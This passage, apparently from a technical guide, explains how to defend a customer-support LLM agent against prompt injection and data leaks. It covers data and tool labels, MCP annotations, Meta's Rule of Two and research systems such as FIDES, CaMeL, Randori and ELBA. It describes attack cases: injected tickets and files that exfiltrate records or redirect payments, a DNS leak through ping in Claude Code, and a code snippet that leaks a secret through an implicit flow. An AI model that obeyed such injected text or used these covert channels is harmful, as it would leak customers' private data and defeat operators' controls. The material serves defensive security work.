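Numeric fields are also easy to mislabel as trusted, because a number can't carry an instruction but can still influence a decision. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted subject line and showed the agent the amount and date, which it had labelled trusted. The agent judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password, without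 breaking any rule. But the person who makes a payment usually chooses its amount, so an outsider could in principle cause the same change without writing any text.

In that test, the researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's own attacks used it. With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack, according to the researchers, who checked by hand the attacks that had appeared to succeed. This is good evidence that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not that a developer could choose the right labels without knowing the attacks in advance.

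Labelling free text requires examining its content, for example with a classifier that looks for card numbers, addresses or phrases typical of prompt injection. The classifier can find a home address in a ticket that the other methods would treat as public. It will miss a paraphrase, an unfamiliar format or a photograph of a letter, and it adds some delay and computation to every item. It is even weaker at detecting injections, because attackers can adapt their wording to evade it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that defences of this kind have failed against attackers who do so.

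The last method is to have a language model label the data. Unlike a pattern-matching program, a model can use context to tell whether "the usual problem" refers to a parcel or an illness. However, this requires a model call for each item, and the text may contain instructions aimed at the model. This method is weakest when the agent itself does the labelling.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) show in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* how that fails even without prompt injection. They attacked a defence that instructs an agent to follow a strict consent procedure whenever it receives a request for information. In one attack, a woman who wants her ex-husband's diagnosis creates a shared page with a blank section for the agent's notes and invites the agent to contribute. The agent treats this as ordinary teamwork rather than a request for information, so it fills in the diagnosis without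 starting the consent procedure. Across three attacks of this sort, between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items leaked, compared with at most 3.0% under the attacks that the defence's designers had found.

Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, labels sensitive records by their origin and owner, and checks every call that writes or shares data. It held leakage to between 0% and 3.3%, while the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. These results can't be attributed to the labels alone, because FlowSeal also adds the mandatory check. It still uses a model to compare outgoing messages with the protected records, but that model doesn't see the conversation. Because the researchers exclude prompt injection from their threat model, the results apply to manipulative requests but not to the note hidden in the support ticket.

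For the support agent, a sensible order is to label data by source first, then use field labels to remove restrictions where the schema justifies it. A classifier or a model can come last, adding restrictions but never lifting them. If this last step misses something, the shop is no worse off than it would be without the step, but false alarms still disrupt work.

Designers must also decide how much text should share one label, since nothing in the model's sequence of tokens marks where one source ends and another begins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open problem and suggests using existing boundaries, such as separate messages or the web address each passage came from. For most agents, the individual tool result is the natural unit. Once the model has read several results together, their labels also apply to what it writes next.

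### Labelling the tools

Some triggers also need labels on tools, because they check what a call could do before the agent makes it. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues label each tool by whether it brings in untrusted input, whether it reads sensitive data, and whether it acts externally or changes state. These are the three parts of the lethal trifecta, with state changes added.

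MCP has a place for such information. Its tool annotations include four yes-or-no hints, which Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a post by the protocol's maintainers:

- *readOnlyHint*: the tool does not modify its environment.
- *destructiveHint*: its changes may destroy something and not merely add to it.
- *idempotentHint*: a client can safely repeat the call with the same arguments.
- *openWorldHint*: the tool deals with outside entities, not a closed set of data.

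If a developer omits a tool's labels, the defaults describe the worst case: a tool that modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The maintainers note that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

For the support agent, the hints leave out much of what a trigger needs:

| Tool | Untrusted input | Sensitive data | External or changes state | Plausible MCP hints |
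|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Yes | Sometimes | No | Read-only, closed world |
| search_help_pages | No | No | No | Read-only, closed world |
| read_customer_record | In the notes | Yes | No | Read-only, closed world |
| send_email | No | No | Yes | Not read-only, open world |
| issue_refund | No | No | Yes | Not read-only, open world |

The first three tools have identical hints, although one reads public pages, one reads private records and one delivers the attacker's text. No hint covers confidentiality. The maintainers acknowledge that "external" may mean outside the company's network or outside one machine, and advise clients to treat whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. That advice would not help with read_ticket, because a developer could honestly describe the ticket system as a closed world. It is the shop's own database, even though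 anyone can write to it.

Coverage is also uneven, and the maintainers report that many servers ship without any annotations. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) surveyed 98,291 tools on the remote servers they could reach through the official MCP registry. They found that the hints were widely used but too coarse to establish whether software can safely retry or undo a tool's effects. Their study did not aim to establish whether a tool leaks data.

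A hint is also only a claim by whoever runs the server. A tool described as read-only can still delete the user's files, so the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. When the maintainers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The shop avoids this problem if it runs its own servers. It can then put its own labels in a metadata field that MCP reserves for such additions, though standard clients will ignore them.

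Of several proposals to extend the hints, the most relevant covers trust and sensitivity and was written by engineers at GitHub and OpenAI. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, it would mark results as well as tools, including marks for sensitive data and for the data's source. A search that returned ten emails could mark each one separately, which would suit a mailbox far better than one label on the search tool. The proposal is still a draft, and the Model Context Protocol group responsible for annotations lists whether to mark results at all as an open question.

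### What a wrong tool label does

Suppose a trigger forbids the lethal trifecta within a session. If someone labels send_email as internal, perhaps because it connects to the shop's own mail server, the enforcement point doesn't count it as an external channel, and the theft of the customer's address doesn't set off the trigger. Nobody would complain about this mistake, because send_email still works, whereas staff would soon complain if a mistake in the other direction made the agent keep losing a harmless tool.

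*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let ping run without approval. This seemingly harmless command tests whether another computer responds, but to find that computer it first sends the computer's name to a domain name server. An injected instruction could make the agent read secret keys from a file and put them in the name, and the lookup would send them to the attacker.

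Labels should describe what a tool can do with a particular resource, not what it is for. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that reads private code acquires the sensitive property and one that writes to a public repository acquires the external property, so the same kind of tool can need different labels for different resources. The shop also has to attach each label to the right tool. MCP doesn't require tool names or server names to be unique across servers, and a server may change its list of tools. If a table identifies a tool only by the name "search" and labels it harmless, that label could be applied to a different search tool.

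Labelling hundreds of tools by hand is slow, so Parkinson and colleagues suggest having a language model read each tool's description, schema and code and propose labels. Ordinary software would check these labels against the permissions the tool declares. Where the source code is available, it would also analyse the code for any path that leads to a network or write operation. For example, if the model labelled search_help_pages as internal but the analysis found that the tool sent each query to an outside analytics company, the software would reject the label and identify the operation that contradicts it.

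They borrow the pattern from automated code repair, where a checker tests each fix that a model suggests, but they have not tried it on tool labels. It seems best suited to finding external channels, because a network call is visible in code. Code rarely shows whether a database column is embarrassing or who typed its contents, so the model's guesses about those properties would often go unchecked. For a remote server run by another company, the shop usually has no code to analyse, and the description that the model reads may contain an injection. Parkinson and colleagues suggest degrees of sensitivity instead of a yes or no, but a trigger would still have to turn the degree into a decision.

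### When harmless records add up

Even perfect labels on individual items can miss information that is sensitive only in combination. Teresa Lunt examined this problem for databases that hold data at several levels of secrecy in *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies* (1989). Aggregation occurs when a collection needs a higher label than any item in it, and inference occurs when someone works out a secret from data they were allowed to see.

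A list of employees' names and a list of salaries may each be harmless, but the link between a name and a salary is sensitive. The designer can store that link separately and give it a higher label. Labelling is harder when sensitivity depends on the quantity of data. One entry in an intelligence agency's phone directory may reveal almost nothing, but the whole directory reveals how the agency is organised, so there is no particular entry that should get the higher label.

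Inference can also draw on data that the system never held. Latanya Sweeney gives an example in *k-Anonymity* (2002). A Massachusetts agency had released health data about state employees without their names, but with their postal codes, birth dates and sex. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. Six people on the list shared his birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his postal code, so she could identify his medical record. Labelling each of the three fields "public" would not have prevented this.

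To detect when the agent has read enough to identify someone, the session state would have to record which facts the agent has read about each person and estimate how many people share that combination. A trigger that only added up sensitivity points would give the same score to one person's birth date, sex and postal code, which together can identify him, as to those three facts drawn from three different customers, which identify nobody. In the Weld case, the number of people sharing the combination fell from six to three to one as facts were added, and how much each fact contributed depended on the facts already known.

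The total would also have to cover all of a recipient's sessions. If the shop starts a new session for each ticket, someone could collect one fact per ticket without coming near the threshold in any session. A record of the agent's reads also can't show what other data the recipient has, such as a voter list. These problems help explain why Surapani and colleagues found aggregation still unsolved across the work they reviewed. Counting the records an agent reads is cruder but much easier.

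### What classifier errors do to a trigger

A classifier that is right 98% of the time on harmless items sounds good enough for a trigger. Whether it is depends on how many items the agent reads. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless item with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false flag in a task with *n* items is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 2% and 60 items, the probability is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. If one flag is enough to withdraw send_email, about seven in ten harmless tasks lose it. Keeping the figure to 5% requires an error rate of about 0.085% per item, or roughly one mistake in 1,200.

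| False flags per item | Task with 6 items | Task with 60 items | Task with 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 70% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.085% | 0.5% | 5% | 16% |

An agent that reads six items per ticket could perhaps live with the 2% classifier. One that searches a mailbox could not.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the classifier wrongly flags one email template, it will flag every message that uses it, so the mistakes will fall on fewer tasks than if they were independent. In the extreme case, where it flags either everything in a task or nothing, a 2% rate per item affects only 2% of tasks. However, the same tasks would then fail every time. An operator can measure the effect by replaying past tasks and counting how many would have tripped the trigger.

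False triggers also make real ones harder to notice. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack and each task has 60 items, the 2% classifier would produce about 700 false triggers for every attack it caught. A person who had to review them all would probably start approving everything, the habit that Parkinson and colleagues describe.

The shop could require several flags before the trigger fires. With the same classifier and 60 items, a two-flag trigger would still fire in 34% of harmless tasks, and the shop would have to require four flags to get below 5%. But the attack on the support agent reads only one customer's record, so a trigger that requires four flagged records would not fire.

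Unlike false flags, which are worst for long harmless tasks, missed records help short attacks most. If a classifier misses 10% of sensitive records and the trigger fires on the first flag, an attacker who takes twenty sensitive records will almost certainly set it off, but one who takes a single record has a 10% chance of avoiding it.

A trigger that requires both labels misses an attack if either label is missing. If separate classifiers each miss 10% of the untrusted tickets and 10% of the sensitive records, then 19% of attacks involving one of each will escape, again assuming independence. Labelling all tickets untrusted by source reduces this to 10%, and also labelling all customer records sensitive by source reduces it to zero. But then, as with the water marks, every honest question about an order trips the trigger too.

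An attacker can also try more than once. If a classifier catches 95% of injected tickets and they file 60 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The chance is higher if they learn from the versions that fail.

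## Narrowing permissions after labelled data has been read

Once data carries labels, the enforcement point needs a rule that maps those labels to permissions. The simplest rule uses one set of flags for the whole session. A more detailed rule keeps a label on each value the agent handles, which takes more work to build but lets the agent keep more of its tools.

### One set of flags for the session

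Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out the coarse method in terms of three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, Meta requires supervision, usually by a person who approves the agent's actions.

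| Permitted pair | Meta's example | How the example restricts the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private details | A person confirms each booking, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions |
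| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's production systems | A filter on authorship keeps out data from untrusted authors |

An agent can also move from one pair to another within a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C while it uses the internet, then makes a one-way switch to B, losing its ability to communicate when it accesses internal systems. The only condition Meta gives for a safe switch is that it must prevent an attack from completing the chain from A through B to C.

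The session state needs only two flags to make this switch automatic, one for untrusted data and one for sensitive data. It doesn't need to track past emails, because an email sent before the agent read a record can't contain that record. However, an agent that read hostile text earlier may have opened a lasting channel, such as a folder shared with an outsider. Anything it later writes to that folder would leak, so the switch also has to close such channels.

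Simon Willison, whose lethal trifecta was one of the rule's two inspirations, objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. An injected instruction might, for example, make it delete a project's files. Meta's wording covers this case because B includes sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent that can delete important files therefore has B even if it never reads anything secret. But a designer who thinks of B as "private data", as in the trifecta, will treat that agent as safe. The rule also deliberately leaves out some harms. Meta says that satisfying it doesn't protect against spam, the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

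### The support agent, call by call

For the support agent, Willison's objection is about issue_refund. The shop's accounts are a sensitive system and a refund changes them, so this one tool provides both B and C. A single untrusted ticket completes the set. By contrast, send_email provides only C. The shop therefore needs two triggers:

- After the agent reads untrusted data, withdraw issue_refund.
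- After it has read both untrusted and sensitive data, withdraw send_email as well.

In this trace, a customer asks where her order is:

| Call | Flags afterwards | Tools still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | All five |
| read_ticket | Untrusted | All except issue_refund |
| search_help_pages | Untrusted | All except issue_refund |
| read_customer_record | Untrusted and sensitive | read_ticket, search_help_pages, read_customer_record |
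| send_email | Untrusted and sensitive | The enforcement point refuses the call, and the same three tools remain |

The attacker's ticket produces the same trace, so the flags block both the theft and the legitimate reply. The agent can still handle tickets that need only the help pages. For an order question, it could send an acknowledgement before opening the record, then leave the full answer as a draft for staff. Refunds always need a person, as they did under the low-water mark.

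### Why labels accumulate

Neither flag can be cleared during the session, because the data that raised it stays in the context. The longer a session lasts, the fewer tools the agent is likely to have. If each item independently has a 10% chance of being untrusted, an agent that reads 20 items has an 88% chance of raising the untrusted flag.

Lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, while Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. If the agent then adds a third document that only Ana and Dev may read, nobody may read the result.

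Retries make accumulation worse. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built Randori, a banking agent that writes a program, runs it and rewrites it if it fails. If a failed attempt has read untrusted data, the rewritten program is also untrusted, because it is based on what went wrong, and it can't send money. Randori therefore tests its programs on an artificial version of the bank account, where every tool result is trustworthy. It runs a program on the real account only after accepting the test result.

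Costa and colleagues measured the downside of accumulation with AgentDojo, the benchmark they used to test FIDES. Their version has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks across four settings, including the messaging service Slack. A user task is ordinary work, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. To test security, the benchmark pairs a user task with an injection task and places the attacker's text in data that the agent may read while doing the user's task. Automatic checks then determine whether each goal was met.

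One of the tested agents keeps a single label for its whole context. In Slack tasks without attacks, it completed 93.3% with its checks off and 20% with them on. In banking, completion fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. Completion didn't drop in travel, because many travel tools may run after an untrusted read as long as no confidential data leaves. The test's policies differed from Meta's Rule of Two. For example, an untrusted read alone was enough to block a bank transfer. The results therefore show that a session-wide label can greatly reduce task completion, but they don't measure the effect of Meta's rule.

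### How FIDES tracks individual values

FIDES keeps most restrictive data out of the model's context, so the context's label rises less often. It works as follows:

1. *Label the messages.* The operator's instructions and the user's request start as trusted and public. Tool results arrive with the labels that their wrappers attached.
2. *Join the labels.* Anything made from several pieces of data is untrusted if one of the pieces is, and only people who may read all the pieces may read it. Since FIDES can't determine which parts of the context influenced a model's response, the response takes the joined label of the whole context.
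3. *Hide restrictive data.* If a field in a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context keeps its existing label.
4. *Pass variables to tools.* The model can use a variable as an argument without seeing its contents. FIDES fills in the contents just before the call, and they keep their own label.
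5. *Let a quarantined model read.* When a task requires reading hidden text, the agent can send the text to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, with the joined label of everything that went into it.
6. *Open a variable if necessary.* If the agent can't choose its next call without seeing an answer, it can open the variable, which raises the label of the context. It can also ask for only a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. A policy may then tolerate the untrusted answer, because a single bit has no room for an injected instruction.
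7. *Check the call.* For a call with consequences, the model must have chosen the call in a trusted context. For a call that sends data out, every recipient must be a permitted reader of that data. If a check fails, the agent receives a refusal and can try something else.

Costa and colleagues point out that the recipient check in the last step doesn't prevent an injection from causing a call, but it limits what the call can leak. If a developer uses only the check for a trusted context, confidential data may still go out, but only when trusted data led to the call. The researchers consider it reasonable to assume that the user intended such a call.

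With FIDES, the support agent could answer an order question without losing access to send_email. The ticket's text goes into a variable, while the customer's identity comes from a field the shop has authenticated. The agent looks up that customer's record and stores it in a second variable. A quarantined model reads both variables and writes a reply, which the agent passes to send_email without reading it. The agent's context is still trusted, and the customer may read both her ticket and her record, so the call passes both checks.

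The attacker's note now reaches only a model that can't call tools. If the agent looked up the victim's record, perhaps by mistake, the check on recipients would still apply. The attacker and staff may read the ticket, and the victim and staff may read the record, so only staff may read a reply based on both.

The attacker can still influence what a variable contains. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. An attacker may also supply false data that contains no instructions, such as a different account number for a payment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this malicious data injection and lists it separately from prompt injection. FIDES lets a developer set conditions on individual arguments, so the shop could accept untrusted text in the body of an email but require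 a trusted payee for a refund.

The results below are for agents using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The task figures come from runs without attacks, and the attack counts cover all four settings.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| One label for the context, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
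| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the agent with one label, but far fewer than the ordinary, unprotected agent. Even with the checks off, FIDES was 23.7 points behind the ordinary agent, mostly because GPT-4o used the variables inconsistently. It sometimes confused their names or made calls it didn't need. In one Slack task, it listed all the channels although the user had already named the right one, and it lost permission to finish the task because the list was untrusted. When Costa and colleagues switched both agents to o1, a model with stronger reasoning, the gap without checks fell to 6.3 points. This suggests that hiding data reduces task completion much less with better models. However, a better model doesn't help when a check correctly refuses a call the task requires.

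The checks also provide the security. With them off, FIDES allowed 21 attacks, because nothing prevented the agent from opening an untrusted variable and carrying on. The tested version didn't restrict answers to yes or no or to a short list, so these results don't show how much such restrictions would help or how attackers could exploit them.

### CaMeL fixes the sequence of calls first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, separates control flow (which calls to make and in what order) from data flow (what passes between them). A privileged model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. As the program runs, an interpreter tracks labels on the program's values and checks them before sensitive calls. A quarantined model can extract values from untrusted text, but it can't add a call to the program.

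For an order question, the support agent's program would read the ticket, look up the ticket's author, get a reply from the quarantined model and send it. An injected request to look up someone else has no effect, since the program contains no such step. However, the program has to anticipate whatever a legitimate ticket might require. An agent using FIDES can read a result and change its plan, though it may lose permissions by doing so.

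Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5 when its label checks were off, but 18 with each model when they were on. The identical results with the checks on suggest that the policy limited completion more than the models' ability did.

Much of CaMeL's protection comes from the fixed program. In 97 of the 144 pairs of banking task and attack, the attacker needs a call or a file read that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so the attack fails without any label check. The remaining 47 pairs are a better test of the labels. Garby and colleagues also found a way around the fixed program. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, the privileged model wrote a loop that could run any tool named in the file. An attacker who controlled the file then controlled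 the agent if the label checks were off, but no attack succeeded with the checks on in the runs that finished.

Randori did better on the same tasks, with its checks always on. It completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours Randori, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and is also allowed to endorse some untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted. It must write these endorsements into its program before it sees the data. Without endorsements, Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 runs and MiMo-v2.5 completed 26.

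Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels can't distinguish a genuine payment request from a fraudulent one in the same untrusted file, so the shop would have to allow both or block both.

### Sub-agents that lose tools as they read

The quarantined models in FIDES and CaMeL can read untrusted text but never have tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a less drastic system, ELBA, that is closer to a permission trigger. An ELBA sub-agent starts with its parent's tools and loses the use of some of them only when it reads data that makes those tools unsafe to use.

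An ELBA agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have, such as writing a file or using the network. Before running a program, ELBA checks that its type permits only the effects the developer has allowed. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. The types alone can't determine what the agent will read, so ELBA also uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a current label for the running computation and updates it with each read. The AgentDojo tests used a low-water mark policy, under which an agent's privileges dropped to those of the source whenever it read untrusted data.

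A parent agent can run a sub-agent inside a block that keeps the sub-agent's label separate from the parent's. The sub-agent reads the data, loses privileges and returns its answer as a sealed value. The parent can pass this value to a tool that checks the value's label, and the parent's own label rises only if it opens the value. At the support desk, each ticket could go to a separate sub-agent, which might lose issue_refund as soon as it read the ticket. The parent would keep its own permissions for the next ticket.

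Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks and 105 task-attack pairs, using Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. With checks on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA's lead with Opus 4.8 was small enough that it could be chance with so few tasks, but ELBA was clearly ahead with every model in the larger set of runs under attack. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call the model again as data arrives.

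| System | Tasks and models | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rerun by Garby and colleagues | Banking; GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 | 0 in completed runs | 38% with both | 67% and 71% |
| Randori | Banking; GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5 | 2 of 1,296 | 65% to 75% | Not tested |
| CaMeL, rerun by Zhou and colleagues | Slack; four models | 0 | 19% to 29% | 62% to 81% |
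| ELBA | Slack; the same four models | 0 | 38% to 48% | 67% to 86% |

All four models in the Slack comparison also resisted every attack with the checks off, so AgentDojo's standard attacks can no longer be used to test whether the checks work. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a complete failure of the model by changing ELBA so that any injected text a sub-agent received became its entire prompt. Over 735 runs per model with the checks off, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded. The benchmark had scored 29 of these runs as successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed them and found the scores were wrong. ELBA again completed far fewer tasks with the checks on, 40% to 48% compared with 67% to 76% without them.

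This is the strongest security result because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists a particular attack or how cleverly the attacker words the injection. But the labels and policies still have to be correct.

### Paraphrase, decisions and memory

An agent seldom copies data word for word, and labels have to survive whatever it does with the data. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways in which the connection can disappear:

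- *Paraphrase.* A hidden instruction on a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo but to reword it. The memo reveals the diagnosis without repeating any of the note's phrases.
- *Decisions.* A poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside server. The agent calls a different tool from the one it would otherwise have used.
- *Memory.* An agent saves a confidential financial forecast in one session. Three days later, in another session, it retrieves the forecast and puts it in a report.

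A system that searched outgoing messages for copied text would miss paraphrases. A session-wide flag covers both paraphrases and decisions influenced by the text, because it doesn't depend on wording. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the enforcement point treats everything the model writes and every call it chooses as untrusted. FIDES does the same for any text the model has opened. This broad coverage comes with many false triggers.

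A session flag doesn't protect text that the agent saves to memory, because the flag disappears with the context while the text remains. The shop would have to save the label with the text and apply it again when the agent retrieves the note. FIDES's formal model labels stored data, but an ordinary notes database would have no place for the labels. Kim and colleagues treat memory that persists between sessions as the most flexible of three levels, and note that relying more on memory brings risks of poisoning and leaks.

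Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint system looks for all three kinds of influence in an agent's logs. It compares meanings to find paraphrases and tracks where saved text came from. To test whether a source influenced a decision, it removes or alters that source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. In the researchers' test of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows detected.

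That gap doesn't mean FIDES would let half the attacks through, because the comparison uses it as a detector that flags known paths from one tool to another. It also flags legitimate research tasks that follow the same paths, which lowers its score. Cai and colleagues count the redirected search as a miss for FIDES, but under Costa and colleagues' rules, an agent that had opened the poisoned result could not make a call that requires a trusted context. FIDES would also block the legitimate version of that call. Cai and colleagues also built the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint is designed to detect. The result is good evidence that NeuroTaint identifies harmful flows more precisely, but not that it provides stronger protection.

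NeuroTaint works offline, so it can't withdraw a permission before an email is sent. The shop could use it afterwards to find out which refusals were unnecessary and which flows the labels missed.

### Leaks through what the agent does

An agent can also reveal a secret without writing any of it down. Shim and colleagues showed this with one of the attacks they used to test FlowSeal. An attacker gives the agent a page that mixes real and invented facts about a person and asks it to clean up the list. The agent refuses to delete certain entries, so the attacker learns that those are real. On a working agent connected to Gmail and Notion, this attack obtained 34.7% of the sensitive items when the defence relied on a model's judgment, and none under FlowSeal. FlowSeal checks the agent's edits to the page as well as its messages.

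Programs have a similar problem. Garby and colleagues show how CaMeL's interpreter could leak whether an account balance is above a threshold, even though it tracks labels. The trick is an old one from research on information flow, and in simplified form looks like this:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

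If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets *tmp* to false and gives it a secret label. The fourth line then does nothing, so *rich* stays true and keeps its public label. The last line depends only on a public value, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, *tmp* stays true and public, the fourth line sets *rich* to false, and no email is sent. Either way, *rich* shows whether the balance is above the threshold but has a public label, because the interpreter can't label a variable on a line it never runs.

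FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that passes directly into a call but not leaks of this kind, where an observer infers information from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee deliberately. They argue that a stricter one would in effect ban any publicly visible write after a secret read, as the session flag does.

Garby and colleagues do provide a stricter guarantee with LLMbda, the small programming language in which they wrote Randori. In LLMbda, every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The language stops a program that tries to change public data because of a secret condition, so the code above would halt at the third line. The researchers prove noninterference, which means that data can influence data at a given label only if its own label permits it to flow there. The proof, which they checked by computer,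 applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. The guarantee doesn't cover endorsed data, and it still relies on developers to label sources correctly and put checks in the tools.

It also allows a small leak, because an observer may learn something from whether the program halted. A single run reveals very little, but CaMeL retries failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracks labels. An attacker who can trigger repeated runs could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

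Permission triggers can leak information in the same way. Suppose the shop labels only its celebrity customers' records as sensitive. An attacker files a ticket that makes the agent look up a name and then send him a harmless email. If the email doesn't arrive, the record probably raised the sensitive flag, which blocked the email, so the person is probably a celebrity customer. He can repeat this for a hundred names. If the shop labels every customer record as sensitive, a blocked email reveals nothing about who the customer is.

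### Choosing between flags and finer tracking

The session flags are enough when an agent's legitimate work rarely needs all three properties of the Rule of Two, as with a research assistant that never accesses private data. They also suit short sessions in which a person can easily finish whatever the agent couldn't. They take little code, and enforcing them doesn't require tracking how the model used what it read.

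Finer tracking may help when legitimate tasks and attacks use the same combination of tools, as they do at the support desk. Whether it does depends on how much the untrusted text must influence the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by this criterion. In 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks, a fixed sequence of calls was enough, sometimes with a quarantined model to read the text. The figure was about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. The remaining tasks required the agent to act on what it found in the data, so if the system hides that data, the agent must either read it and lose permissions or fail the task.

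Order questions fit the fixed sequence well, because the agent always reads the ticket, looks up its author and replies to that customer. Hiding the text in variables would let the agent do most of the work that the session flags block here. The shop would have to write a wrapper for each tool, teach the model to use variables and pay for extra model calls. When a ticket asks the shop to fix an unusual problem, the agent has no fixed sequence to follow. Finer tracking adds little in that case, and the shop can keep the session flags and pass the ticket to a person.

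## Setting limits on the number and pace of tool calls

Once the support agent has read both a ticket and a customer record, the session flags remove send_email, but the agent can still read more customer records. The first record already marked the session as sensitive, so reading a four-hundredth adds no further restrictions. If the agent has an unlabelled outside channel, or if a member of staff approves a draft without reading it closely, all of those records could be leaked at once. A limit on the number of reads would stop the agent from collecting so many. It would also stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, even if nobody has attacked it.

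### What to count

Tool calls are the easiest thing to count because the enforcement point already handles each one, but their number is a poor measure of how much the agent has learned or done.

| Count | What a high figure suggests | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | A loop, or a task that has gone astray | One call may return one record or thousands |
| Records | Harvesting | Rereading one record ten times looks like reading ten |
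| Bytes | Bulk copying | One photograph outweighs thousands of addresses |
| Distinct resources | Harvesting, or a search for something to steal | A legitimate monthly report may cover every customer |
| Refusals | Probing for permissions the agent lacks | A badly configured tool causes them too |
| Irreversible effects | Damage in progress | Somebody has to decide which effects qualify |

For an ordinary support ticket, the most useful count is probably the number of distinct customers whose records the agent has read. A legitimate ticket usually concerns one or two people, even if the agent rereads their details many times. A Chinese Wall policy with one dataset per customer is the same rule with a limit of one.

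Emails and refunds should have their own limits, because the shop can't recall an email and may struggle to recover a refund. A legitimate ticket requires very few of either, so the limits can be low, perhaps two emails and one refund per ticket.

Counting records is slightly harder than counting calls, because the number of records a search will return isn't known until the tool has run. The enforcement point can count them before passing the result to the model, or it can cap the number of results in the request. Agents can also exceed a limit by making calls in parallel. If the limit is ten and two calls arrive when the count is nine, the enforcement point will allow both if it checks them before updating the count. It therefore has to reserve the allowance in the same step as the check, then return whatever the call didn't use.

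### Windows and buckets

A limit on the total number of tool calls in a session restricts how much an agent can take, and a limit on their pace restricts how fast it can do so, which gives people time to notice. Pace limits need a rule for when old calls stop counting, and three such rules are common.

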